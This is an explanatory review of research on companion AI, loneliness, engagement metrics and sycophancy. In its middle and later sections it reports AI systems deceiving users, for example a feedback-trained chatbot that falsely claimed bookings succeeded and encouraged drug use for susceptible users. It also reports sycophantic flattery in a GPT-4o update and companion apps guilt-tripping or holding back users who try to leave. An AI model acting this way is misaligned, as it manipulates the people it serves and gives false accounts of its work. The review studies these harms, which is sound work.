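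The 2002 follow-up, *Internet Paradox Revisited*, largely reversed the result. The researchers tracked 208 participants from the same project for up to three years and found that the harmful effects had mostly faded. They also studied 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. In this group, internet use generally predicted more communication, more social involvement and better wellbeing. But while extraverts and people with more social support did better the more they used the internet, introverts and people with less support did worse. This fits the rich-get-richer hypothesis and counts against the compensation hypothesis.

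One likely reason for the reversal is that many of users' friends and relatives had come online within a few years. In 1995 most of them were still offline, so new users spent their time online with strangers or alone. Spending time with a companion AI is closer to the situation in 1995, and that will not change as years pass.

In a survey of 1,210 Dutch teenagers aged 10 to 17, published in 2007, Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter tested displacement against stimulation and found that the benefits of chatting online depended on who the teenagers talked to. Those who used instant messaging more, mostly with existing friends, spent more time with those friends and had better friendships, and through these they had higher wellbeing. Public chatrooms, where teenagers more often talked to strangers, showed no such benefit. The results supported stimulation and not displacement, but the survey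 took place at a single point in time, and popular teenagers may simply have more people to message.

The communication researcher Jeffrey Hall tested displacement with better designs. In a 2019 paper, Hall, Michael Kearney and Chong Xing followed a national panel of American adults from 2009 to 2011, when social media use was growing fast. People whose use increased did not see less of others as a result. The researchers then texted questions to 116 people five times a day for five days, and again found no sign that social media use was crowding out time with people. In a later experiment, Hall and other colleagues assigned 130 people to use social media as usual or to give it up for one, two, three or four weeks. Giving it up had no detectable effect on loneliness or on how good people's days were.

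Research on social media has given little support to the fear that time online must come out of time with friends. People can take that time from other activities, such as television and housework. The finding may not apply to companion AI, which is a closer substitute for human company than a news feed is. People may be less likely to want to talk to somebody after an hour of talking to a companion than after an hour of scrolling. Randomised trials of AI companions can test this by measuring how much time users spend with other people.

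### Leading to people or away from them

In a 2018 review, Rebecca Nowland, Elizabeth Necka and John Cacioppo offered an explanation for these mixed results. In their account, the internet reduces loneliness when people use it as a "way station" to other people, strengthening existing friendships or forming new ones. It deepens loneliness when they use it to escape from people and the pain of dealing with them. The effect therefore depends less on how much people use the internet than on what that use leads to.

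They also thought that loneliness affects how people use the internet. Lonely people more often prefer to socialise online, and they are more likely to do it in place of seeing others. So the people who could gain most from using the internet as a way station are the least likely to use it that way without help. This would explain why Kraut's less-supported users did worse, and it fits Sheldon and colleagues' finding that the students who felt most disconnected had the most trouble cutting back on Facebook. But the model is assembled from other people's studies, many of them correlational, and people might also retreat to the internet because their lives have already got worse.

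The distinction separates evenings that would look the same in a usage log. If the man in the new city spends twenty minutes with the companion working out what to write to the old friend, and then writes it, the companion has been a way station. If he spends the twenty minutes talking about how little the friend deserves him, it has been a retreat. The model is less useful for evaluating an evening when he just talks about football.

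The strongest evidence that people can be better off with less of a medium they choose to use comes from a Facebook experiment, published in 2020 as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. In the autumn of 2018, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow recruited 2,743 American users and asked how much money each would want for deactivating Facebook for four weeks. 61% would accept less than $102, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen subset of this group to deactivate.

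Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day for the average participant. People spent more time offline instead of moving to other websites. Some of that time went to friends and family and a good deal to watching television alone, so Facebook had been displacing some contact with people. Participants' overall wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The improvement was clearest for happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, and much less clear for loneliness. Participants also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

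Several weeks after the experiment ended, the people who had deactivated were still using Facebook's mobile app about 22% less than the others, and they now wanted less money to give it up again. Some of them had apparently overestimated what Facebook was worth to them and realized this only after they stopped using it.

The result is limited evidence about substitutes for company. The study excluded everyone who would have refused $102 to give up Facebook, and they may be the people who depend on it most, whether it helps or harms them. Unlike giving up a companion AI, giving up Facebook also means losing some contact with friends. An isolated person who deactivated a companion would also gain an hour, but might have nobody to spend it with. In the University at Buffalo release, Jaye Derrick similarly said that turning to television instead of family and friends may do harm, but that it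 may comfort people who can't see anyone because of illness or circumstances.

### Conditions under which substitution harms

The research on older media suggests that a substitute for company is more likely to do harm under these conditions:

- The person has no lasting, caring relationships besides the substitute. The evidence that people do badly without such relationships is strong. Whether a substitute makes matters worse for someone who would have been alone anyway is a separate question, and the evidence on that is weak.
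- The person spends a large part of the day on it out of habit. The evidence is strong that ordinary Facebook users benefit a little from a month without it, and weak for any other medium.
- It takes the place of time with people. The evidence is weak, because the Facebook experiment found some displacement, while Hall's studies found none and Kraut's early result faded.
- The person uses it to get away from people in general. The evidence is weak and mostly correlational. Getting away from particular people who are cruel may be sensible.
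- The person has little support to begin with. The evidence is weak, resting mainly on Kraut's sample from the late 1990s, and for someone who is housebound the opposite may be true.
- It improves the person's mood enough that they stop looking for company, while leaving them as lonely as before. The evidence is weak. Stein and colleagues found better mood without less loneliness, but they did not follow anyone to see whether the search for company stopped.

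## Why engagement and ratings mislead a system about what users want

A developer can't follow its users for a year to see whether they make friends. It can record their *engagement*, or how much they use the product, through measures such as session length, message count and how often they come back. Many products also let users rate a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Developers use both as *proxies*, quick measures that stand in for the outcome they care about.

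The profit motive matters when a product built around engagement and ratings leaves people worse off, but a developer who wanted only the good of its users could also mistake those measures for what users want.

### Chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have refilled it without worrying. The paper turns this into a mathematical model of a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. The model is meant for feeds of posts and videos, but an item in the feed could equally be one exchange with a companion AI.

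In the model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is in front of it, and after each item it carries the user straight on to the next with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". The reflective self thinks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. After each item, it still has something to gain with probability q, which they call the content's "span". While it does, an item is worth v on average. Every item also takes time the user could have spent on something else worth 1.

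The expected length of a session has two parts. The user always consumes a first item. The chance that the reflective self is still gaining at the second item is q, at the third q², and so on, and the sum 1 + q + q² + … equals 1/(1 − q). During this stretch the impulsive self makes no difference, because the reflective self wants to continue anyway. After that the user would like to leave, but stays for one more item with probability p, for a second with probability p², and so on. This adds p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) items. Therefore:

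expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The user gains v from each item in the first stretch, gains nothing from the later ones, and pays 1 for every item:

expected net value = v/(1 − q) − expected session length

The reflective self can estimate this before opening the app, and stays away if the net value is below zero.

Suppose the man in the new city gets a value of 2 from each worthwhile exchange with his companion. The table compares five versions of the companion.

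| Version of the companion | p | q | Exchanges per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14, if he came | −4, so he stays away |
| A little more worthwhile | 0.5 | 0.875 | 9 | 7 |
| Much more worthwhile | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |

Two of the new versions produce sessions of nine exchanges. A developer who tested them side by side would have no reason to prefer either, although one gives the man a net value of 7 and the other 1.

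If the developer makes the original version a little harder to put down with each change, sessions keep getting longer and every test looks like a success. At p = 0.83, sessions reach ten exchanges and the net value falls to zero. Beyond that point, the man stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the setting that produces the longest sessions is always the one at which the user gains nothing. They suggest that this explains why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

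Longer sessions can also mislead a developer when users aren't acting on impulse, if the product keeps them interested for more items but each item is worth less to them. A series of long instructional videos may hold people's attention when one short video would have taught them the same thing. Similarly, an assistant could take twenty exchanges to help with a letter that needed five.

According to the paper, engagement can be a good guide. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising session length comes close to maximising value for the user. Moreishness isn't always bad either, since the qualities that make something hard to put down may also make it better. Suppose that in the man's case v = 2 + p, while q stays at 0.8. His net value rises from 5 when p is zero to about 6.5 when p is 0.55, then starts to fall.

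### What p and q mean in a companion

In a companion AI, q is higher when there is more to discuss that the user would be glad to have discussed. For instance, the companion might remember last week's conversation about the old friend, or move from the friend's silence to what the user could write to him. Better replies raise v. A companion raises p by ending each message with a teaser, sending another message when the user stops replying, or offering ready-made replies that the user can send with a tap.

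The last of these removes a natural stopping point. Someone watching a feed can continue by doing nothing, but someone talking to a companion usually has to write something. In an extension of the model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that having to choose the next item interrupts the impulsive self, though previews of the options can reactivate it. Having to write a message may have a similar effect.

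Many features affect both probabilities. A question at the end of a reply may be a hook, or it may be the question that the user most needed to hear. So a developer can't work out p and q from a list of features and has to look for other evidence. The paper suggests several kinds:

- Ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare this with how long they stayed. The difference should be p/(1 − p).
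- Offer a pause during the session. Someone who is still getting something out of it will carry on, so if many people leave at the pause, p was probably high.
- Ask people after each session how satisfied they are. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very moreish.
- Count how many people come at all. Longer sessions with fewer visitors are a warning sign.

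None of these is a good target by itself. A developer could eliminate regretted time by driving everyone away.

The model also simplifies users in ways that matter for companionship. It assumes they can foresee how a typical visit will go, but some people in the 2018 Facebook experiment had apparently overestimated the site's value to them. A user who makes that mistake might keep visiting even when the net value is −4. The model also leaves out habit, which Kleinberg and colleagues suggest adding in later work.

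The value of what people give up to use the app also varies. If the man has no football on Thursdays and nobody to call, he might give up only 0.5 per exchange. The version of the companion with p = 0.9 would then have a net value of 3 for him, and he would keep using it for fourteen exchanges a night. An app that drives away people with full lives can therefore keep the isolated ones. In the model, he is better off using it, but the model includes only what he could have done that evening, not the friends he might have made by spring if he had spent his evenings elsewhere.

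### Can users steer the system themselves?

Perhaps users can correct the system by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models what this would require. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with what an algorithm offers, and the impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm learns from users' choices and offers whatever it expects to produce the most engagement.

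Suppose a companion AI can agree with a man's account of a friend, which keeps him talking for 30 minutes, or question it, which keeps him talking for 10 but benefits him more. If he accepts both kinds of conversation whenever they are offered, an algorithm that maximizes talking time will offer the agreeable one. Questioning produces more talking time on average only if he turns down the agreeable conversation more than two-thirds of the time. Each time he refuses, he gives up a chat that he would have got something out of, in return for better conversations later.

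Shirali proves that this is worth doing only for users who plan beyond a critical horizon, which can be long. Users who plan over a shorter period end up serving the algorithm's objective. Other users make the task harder, because the algorithm starts with an estimate based on everyone, and the tempting option is best for some people. One of the paper's examples is a therapy chatbot whose affirming mode can prolong conversations while delaying progress.

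A product can help by giving users an extra button whose only function is to register that they don't want what they're getting, which makes the critical horizon much shorter. This result is purely mathematical and assumes an algorithm that responds perfectly to its users' strategies. Users of companion AI can already do something similar by telling it to stop agreeing. But the Elon University survey respondent who constantly had to repeat that instruction carried much the same burden as the users in the model.

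### What people give a thumbs up

A rating looks like a better signal than session length because it expresses the user's opinion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines what users rate highly in conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic. The paper looks for conversations that could *disempower* users, meaning lead them to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

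They studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from none to severe on three scales. A conversation about the man's quarrel with his friend could be rated above "none" on all three. Claude might distort his view of reality by confirming his suspicion that the friend has been mocking him behind his back. It might distort his value judgement by calling the friend toxic. It might also distort his actions by writing the message ending the friendship, which he then sends unchanged. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

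Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Claude's potential to distort a user's view of reality usually came from agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely from inventing something. The most common subject in these cases was what another person was thinking or feeling.

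To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated over about a year. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were still above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values. The low ratings are partly to be expected, because regret was one of the signs the classifier looked for. Still, the contrast is consistent with people marking a conversation down only for harm they have noticed. For example, a user whom Claude has wrongly convinced that his friend despises him has no reason to complain about the conversation.

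The comparison has important limits. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so users may have been grateful for something else in it. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The measure is mostly of potential harm, because a single transcript rarely shows what someone did next. However, the same pattern appeared within each subject area, which is evidence against the explanation that people simply give higher ratings when they talk about personal matters.

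They then tested a reward model, which developers use to train assistants. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model's scores to select among them. This barely changed how common disempowering replies were. The reward model did not show the bias found in the thumbs data, but it did little to discourage such replies. Because the prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

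### Training on ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that shows what can happen when developers train a model directly on users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to produce more of what had earned a thumbs up and less of what had earned a thumbs down.

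In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and others rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to use clues in users' backgrounds to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged the first group while giving the second appropriate advice. This happened even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. An average over all users would hardly have changed, and the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (affirming a user's views or actions whether or not they deserve it).

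In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the data.

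The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, but the result is a reason not to take a system's stated concern for someone's needs as evidence that it serves them.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does. The researchers chose how the simulated users would respond and built in the weakness that the model exploited. The models are also small by today's standards, although a larger one, with 27 billion parameters, behaved the same way. The result is worth taking seriously because it required so few susceptible users.

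On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

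Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it relied on the evaluations and user results. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, quoted in a forum post called *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

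OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let testers' misgivings block a release even when the metrics look good. The company altered several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. But the episode shows that a model can do well in a trial with real users and its developer can still regret releasing it within days. Only randomised trials can settle whether agreeable replies harm the people who like them.

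### Paid by the hour

Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that companies selling AI companions also have a financial reason to treat engagement as success. They call this the "engagement–wellbeing paradox". A company that promises to relieve loneliness earns more from customers who stay attached to the product, and may lose those who find company elsewhere.

The strength of the incentive depends on how the company makes money. A flat monthly fee brings in the same amount whether someone talks for ten minutes a day or three hours, and long conversations cost more to run, so it mainly rewards getting users to renew. Selling extras such as romantic or sexual content rewards deeper attachment, and advertising rewards time spent in the app. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate from the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three US cents per hour of use from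 subscriptions, and that advertising like that on social media could increase this fivefold.

Their article is a theoretical argument and does not measure the apps' effects on users. It also leaves out general assistants, which account for most companionship use and whose makers have different incentives. They accept that a company and its users share some interests, since people pay for something they value, but they think these interests diverge when a company can keep people longer by making them more dependent.

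An audit of what companions do when a user tries to leave provides more direct evidence. In the two-selves model, a goodbye is an unusually clear signal that the reflective self has finished, so time spent after it comes largely from p.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. Across three datasets, they did so in only 12% to 23% of conversations, but in more than half of the longest ones. The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user on six popular companion apps, 200 times on each. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said something like "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's reply.

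On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation. The share was 13.5% on Chai, 26.5% on Character.ai, 31% on Replika, 57% on Talkie and 59% on PolyBuzz. Most often, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, it said that it would suffer or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, never did any of this, so a companion can evidently let users leave without manipulating them. The audit can't show whether the other companies intended these replies or their models had learned them from fiction and users' ratings.

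De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by asking 1,161 adults to chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered either neutrally or with one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange with the same manipulative replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

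| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer, and hinting at something more worked best. In a third experiment, with 1,160 adults, this hint raised curiosity but did not change how much people expected to enjoy continuing, whether the earlier conversation had lasted 5 minutes or 15, so expected enjoyment was not why they stayed. In a sample of participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go, and more than two in five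 answered politely, as if to avoid hurting Jessie's feelings.

The effects are large in relative terms, but even the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half. The participants were also paid, had just met Jessie, and had instructions to wait for a response. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find it harder to leave, or might know the trick and ignore it.

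### Do companies lose users who regret their time?

A company has a reason to care about regret, because users who feel worse for using a product can cancel. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many users in the long run. In the two-selves model, too, the man leaves once the companion becomes too hard to put down. OpenAI withdrew its update after a few days, partly because of user feedback. Judging a product by how many people are still paying after a year would avoid some of the mistakes of judging it by session length.

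The threat of losing users is a weak protection, though. In the original example, the man would get a net value of 5 from a companion with no impulsive pull, and he leaves only when that value falls below zero. Between those points, the developer can double the length of his sessions, from five exchanges to ten, without losing him. Competition could narrow that range if he knew of a better companion and could switch easily, but he may be reluctant to start again with one that has no information about him.

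Return visits are also an ambiguous sign. Sheldon and colleagues found that feeling disconnected drove people back to Facebook, but using it did not remove the feeling. A company could have high renewal rates among customers who are as lonely as when they joined.

When rating their intention to quit, participants objected to a companion that begged or grabbed them. The promise of one more thing made them no more likely to want to quit than a neutral goodbye did, although they recognised it as more manipulative. These ratings suggest that a company that watched only its cancellations would have reason to drop the grabbing and keep the promise of one more thing, which was the most effective tactic. However, participants were imagining an app after reading a single exchange, and people who met the same tactic every night might tire of it.

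## Whether the AI behaviour that users like does them good

People may tire of both friendly and manipulative companions, and an experiment lasting one afternoon would be too short to show this. To find out whether the behaviour that users like also does them good, researchers have to change how the AI behaves, keep everything else the same, and measure both its appeal and its effects over time. Several recent trials do at least part of this, some by varying how much the AI acts like a friend and others by varying how readily it agrees with users.

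### Four weeks with a friendlier AI

In the longest of these trials, Kirk and colleagues varied *relationship-seeking*, meaning behaviour that invites a personal bond, such as self-disclosure, simulated emotion and signs of interest in the user's life. Setting this behaviour through the AI's prompt is unreliable, because users can talk an AI out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a change of style halfway through a conversation, prompted models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking.

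The researchers used a *steering vector* instead. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. By training on pairs of replies, one of which sought a relationship and one of which avoided it, the researchers found a direction in these numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking. They then added a multiple of it while the model was running:

steered activations = original activations + λ × v

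Here v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. A positive λ makes the model more relationship-seeking, a negative λ makes it more distant, and zero leaves it unchanged. The same requests to change style had little effect on the steered model. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download and modify.

The main trial randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to a version of the AI with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They were to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomised whether they discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the AI could remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and were questioned again about a month later.

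The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero) in the four-week trial.

| Measure | Scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | 0 to 100 | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | 0 to 100 | +4 |
| Helpful, month's average | 0 to 100 | +0.2, not distinguishable from zero |
| Mood after a conversation | 0 to 100 | +2.5 |
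| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | 0 to 100 | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 0 to 100 | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | Standard deviations | 0.00 |
| Social health after a month | Standard deviations | +0.04, not distinguishable from zero |

The relationship-seeking AI's early advantage in engagingness shrank as people gradually lost interest in it and warmed to the distant one. Developers usually collect ratings after one conversation, and doing so here would have overestimated the lasting advantage nearly threefold. The improvement in mood also faded over the month.

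The scores for emotional and social health come from standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which is narrow enough to exclude even the small gain of 0.09 that people got from giving up Facebook for four weeks. The interval for social health runs from −0.02 to 0.10, so a small benefit remains possible.

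The model's appeal peaked at λ = 0.5 and fell at λ = 1, perhaps because heavy displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off. Sadness at parting, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future also peaked at 0.5. A developer who adjusted the model until its ratings stopped rising would therefore avoid the extreme version but settle on the one that people were saddest to leave. Commercial models are already close to it. Kirk and colleagues had an AI grade 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model scored about the same as their own model at λ = 0.28.

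Personal conversations were more engaging than political ones at first, but not over the full month, and participants found them less helpful. By the end, people who had personal conversations reported slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who had debated policy. This may have been a missed benefit more than a harm, since the personal-conversation group ended up with about the same emotional health as people who had only one conversation. That comparison is weaker evidence because participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

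### Did wanting separate from liking?

Research on addiction distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel driven to keep playing long after it stops being fun. Kirk and colleagues think something similar, though milder, happened in their trial. Over the four weeks, people found relationship-seeking AI less and less appealing, yet the sadness they felt each Friday when the week's conversations ended grew. The researchers call this sadness *separation distress* and treat it as a sign of wanting.

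There are several reasons to doubt this reading. Separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI for good. Until then, the question was about a weekend break. Someone can be sad on the last day of a holiday that was starting to bore them without having developed a craving for it. The measure also rests on a single statement, so it is hard to tell what kind of sadness people had in mind.

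The extra rise in distress with relationship-seeking AI was also small. Distress grew by 1.9 points a week on average across all versions, and by 0.61 points more for each unit of λ. The relationship-seeking versions were on average 1.5 units above the relationship-avoiding ones, so the gap in distress between them widened by about 0.9 points a week, or less than 3 points out of 100 from the first Friday to the last.

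The researchers paid participants £12 an hour plus bonuses, so some may also have been sorry to lose easy work. That could explain part of the rise in distress that all the groups shared, but not why relationship-seeking AI caused more distress than the distant version, since everyone was paid the same.

Liking and wanting also diverged only in how they changed over time. Even in the twentieth session, people found the relationship-seeking AI 4 points more engaging. So they were sadder to lose the version they still liked better, which is what we would expect if liking and wanting had not diverged.

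Participants who had talked to relationship-seeking AI were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers before the trial. This is better evidence for wanting because the question was about AI in general, so the answers depend less on how people felt about the trial ending. A single conversation had no detectable effect on answers to the same question a month later, which suggests that the effect came from repeated use.

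The researchers also looked for a sign of attachment in participants' behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time for no extra pay. Forty-four percent accepted, and the odds of accepting were twice as high as after a single conversation. But the relationship-seeking versions did not get more goodbyes on average, because the most distant version got many too. Some people may just have been polite, as many were to Jessie in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

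Averages could hide a few people who were becoming dependent, so Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had gone up or down. Both rose for 45%, and 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less. They call the second pattern a signal of dependency formation, which is too strong for the main analysis because it used only the direction of each change. Someone who enjoyed the conversations slightly less by the end and felt a little sad in the last week would fit the pattern.

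The comparison between versions is more useful than the 23%. This pattern was about four percentage points more common among people who talked to relationship-seeking AI than among those who talked to the distant kind, or one extra person in every 23. Between people who discussed personal topics with relationship-seeking AI and people who discussed policy with distant AI, the difference was one extra person in every 11.

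These results support the claim that a month with a friendlier AI increased people's appetite for AI companionship without improving their wellbeing, which is a weaker claim than dependence. The trial fixed the number of conversations, so we don't know whether people would have kept using the AI as they enjoyed it less. Sheldon and colleagues could observe something closer to wanting in their Facebook study, because the students were free to choose whether to return to the site.

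### When the AI takes the user's side

The steering vector changed sycophancy as well as friendliness. In tests of the model, the rate of sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though these tests covered a somewhat wider range of λ than the trial. Participants who preferred the friendlier AI may therefore have done so partly because it agreed with them more.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied agreement more directly. Across 11 widely used models, the AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

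They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined that they were the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticised their actions. Everyone rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how the ratings of people who received endorsement differed from those of people who received criticism.

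| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People also rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to the AI for similar questions. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people already had their own view of what had happened. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had read or heard criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

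In these experiments, the assistant's verdict influenced people's judgement, but its tone made no detectable difference to how right they thought they were or to their willingness to repair the relationship. For the man in the new city, this would mean that an assistant could be warm about the move and his loneliness without agreeing that the old friend is not worth keeping.

The results are hard to interpret, however, because both kinds of reply took a side. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. Likewise, if the man's assistant avoids discussing whether the friend is worth keeping, he may assume that it agrees with him.

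Repairing a relationship is also not always good. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had judged the participant to be at fault, so an apology was probably due. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right to refuse to apologise. If the man's friend is the one who never paid him back, the man's being less willing to make up would not be a sign of harm. The experiments also measured intentions on the same day and did not follow up to see whether participants apologised.

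### Feeling understood

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people to find out how an AI's agreement affects users' other relationships. They compared sycophantic AI with a neutral version that presented several perspectives. GPT-4o wrote each neutral reply, and a second step removed any remaining validating language.

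In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and said what help they would want with it. They considered emotional support much more important when it came from someone close to them than from an AI, by 0.77 standard deviations. The difference was almost as large for recognition of their strengths and validation of their views, at 0.64. They valued practical advice about equally from either source.

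Sycophantic AI supplied the kinds of support that people mainly wanted from each other. In the second study, 391 people discussed a situation with one of the two versions. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher for emotional support and validation, but not for practical advice. In the third study, with 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same situation, and were more likely to feel that they had talked about it enough. This could be harmless if the matter was small, but if the man in the new city feels that he has already talked enough about his friend, he has less reason to ring his sister, who may know why the friend has gone quiet.

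The fourth study lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 American adults. Those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations with it about subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, because agreement is most likely to do harm there. Everyday conversations would probably show smaller effects.

After each conversation, people who talked to the sycophantic AI reported feeling better and more understood than people who talked to the neutral one. They also became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. This gap was one of four primary outcomes, on which the researchers had planned to base their main conclusions. The groups did not detectably differ on the other three, which were how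 well people felt understood by others, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person.

The paper's title refers to lower satisfaction with social life. People who had the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, which puts the average person in the sycophantic group near the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. The two groups did not differ in time spent with other people or in emotional wellbeing.

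Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to measure satisfaction, but as an exploratory outcome. A study with many exploratory outcomes has more chances to produce a striking result by luck, so this finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The figures also compare two kinds of AI, so a difference could arise because the neutral AI made people more satisfied.

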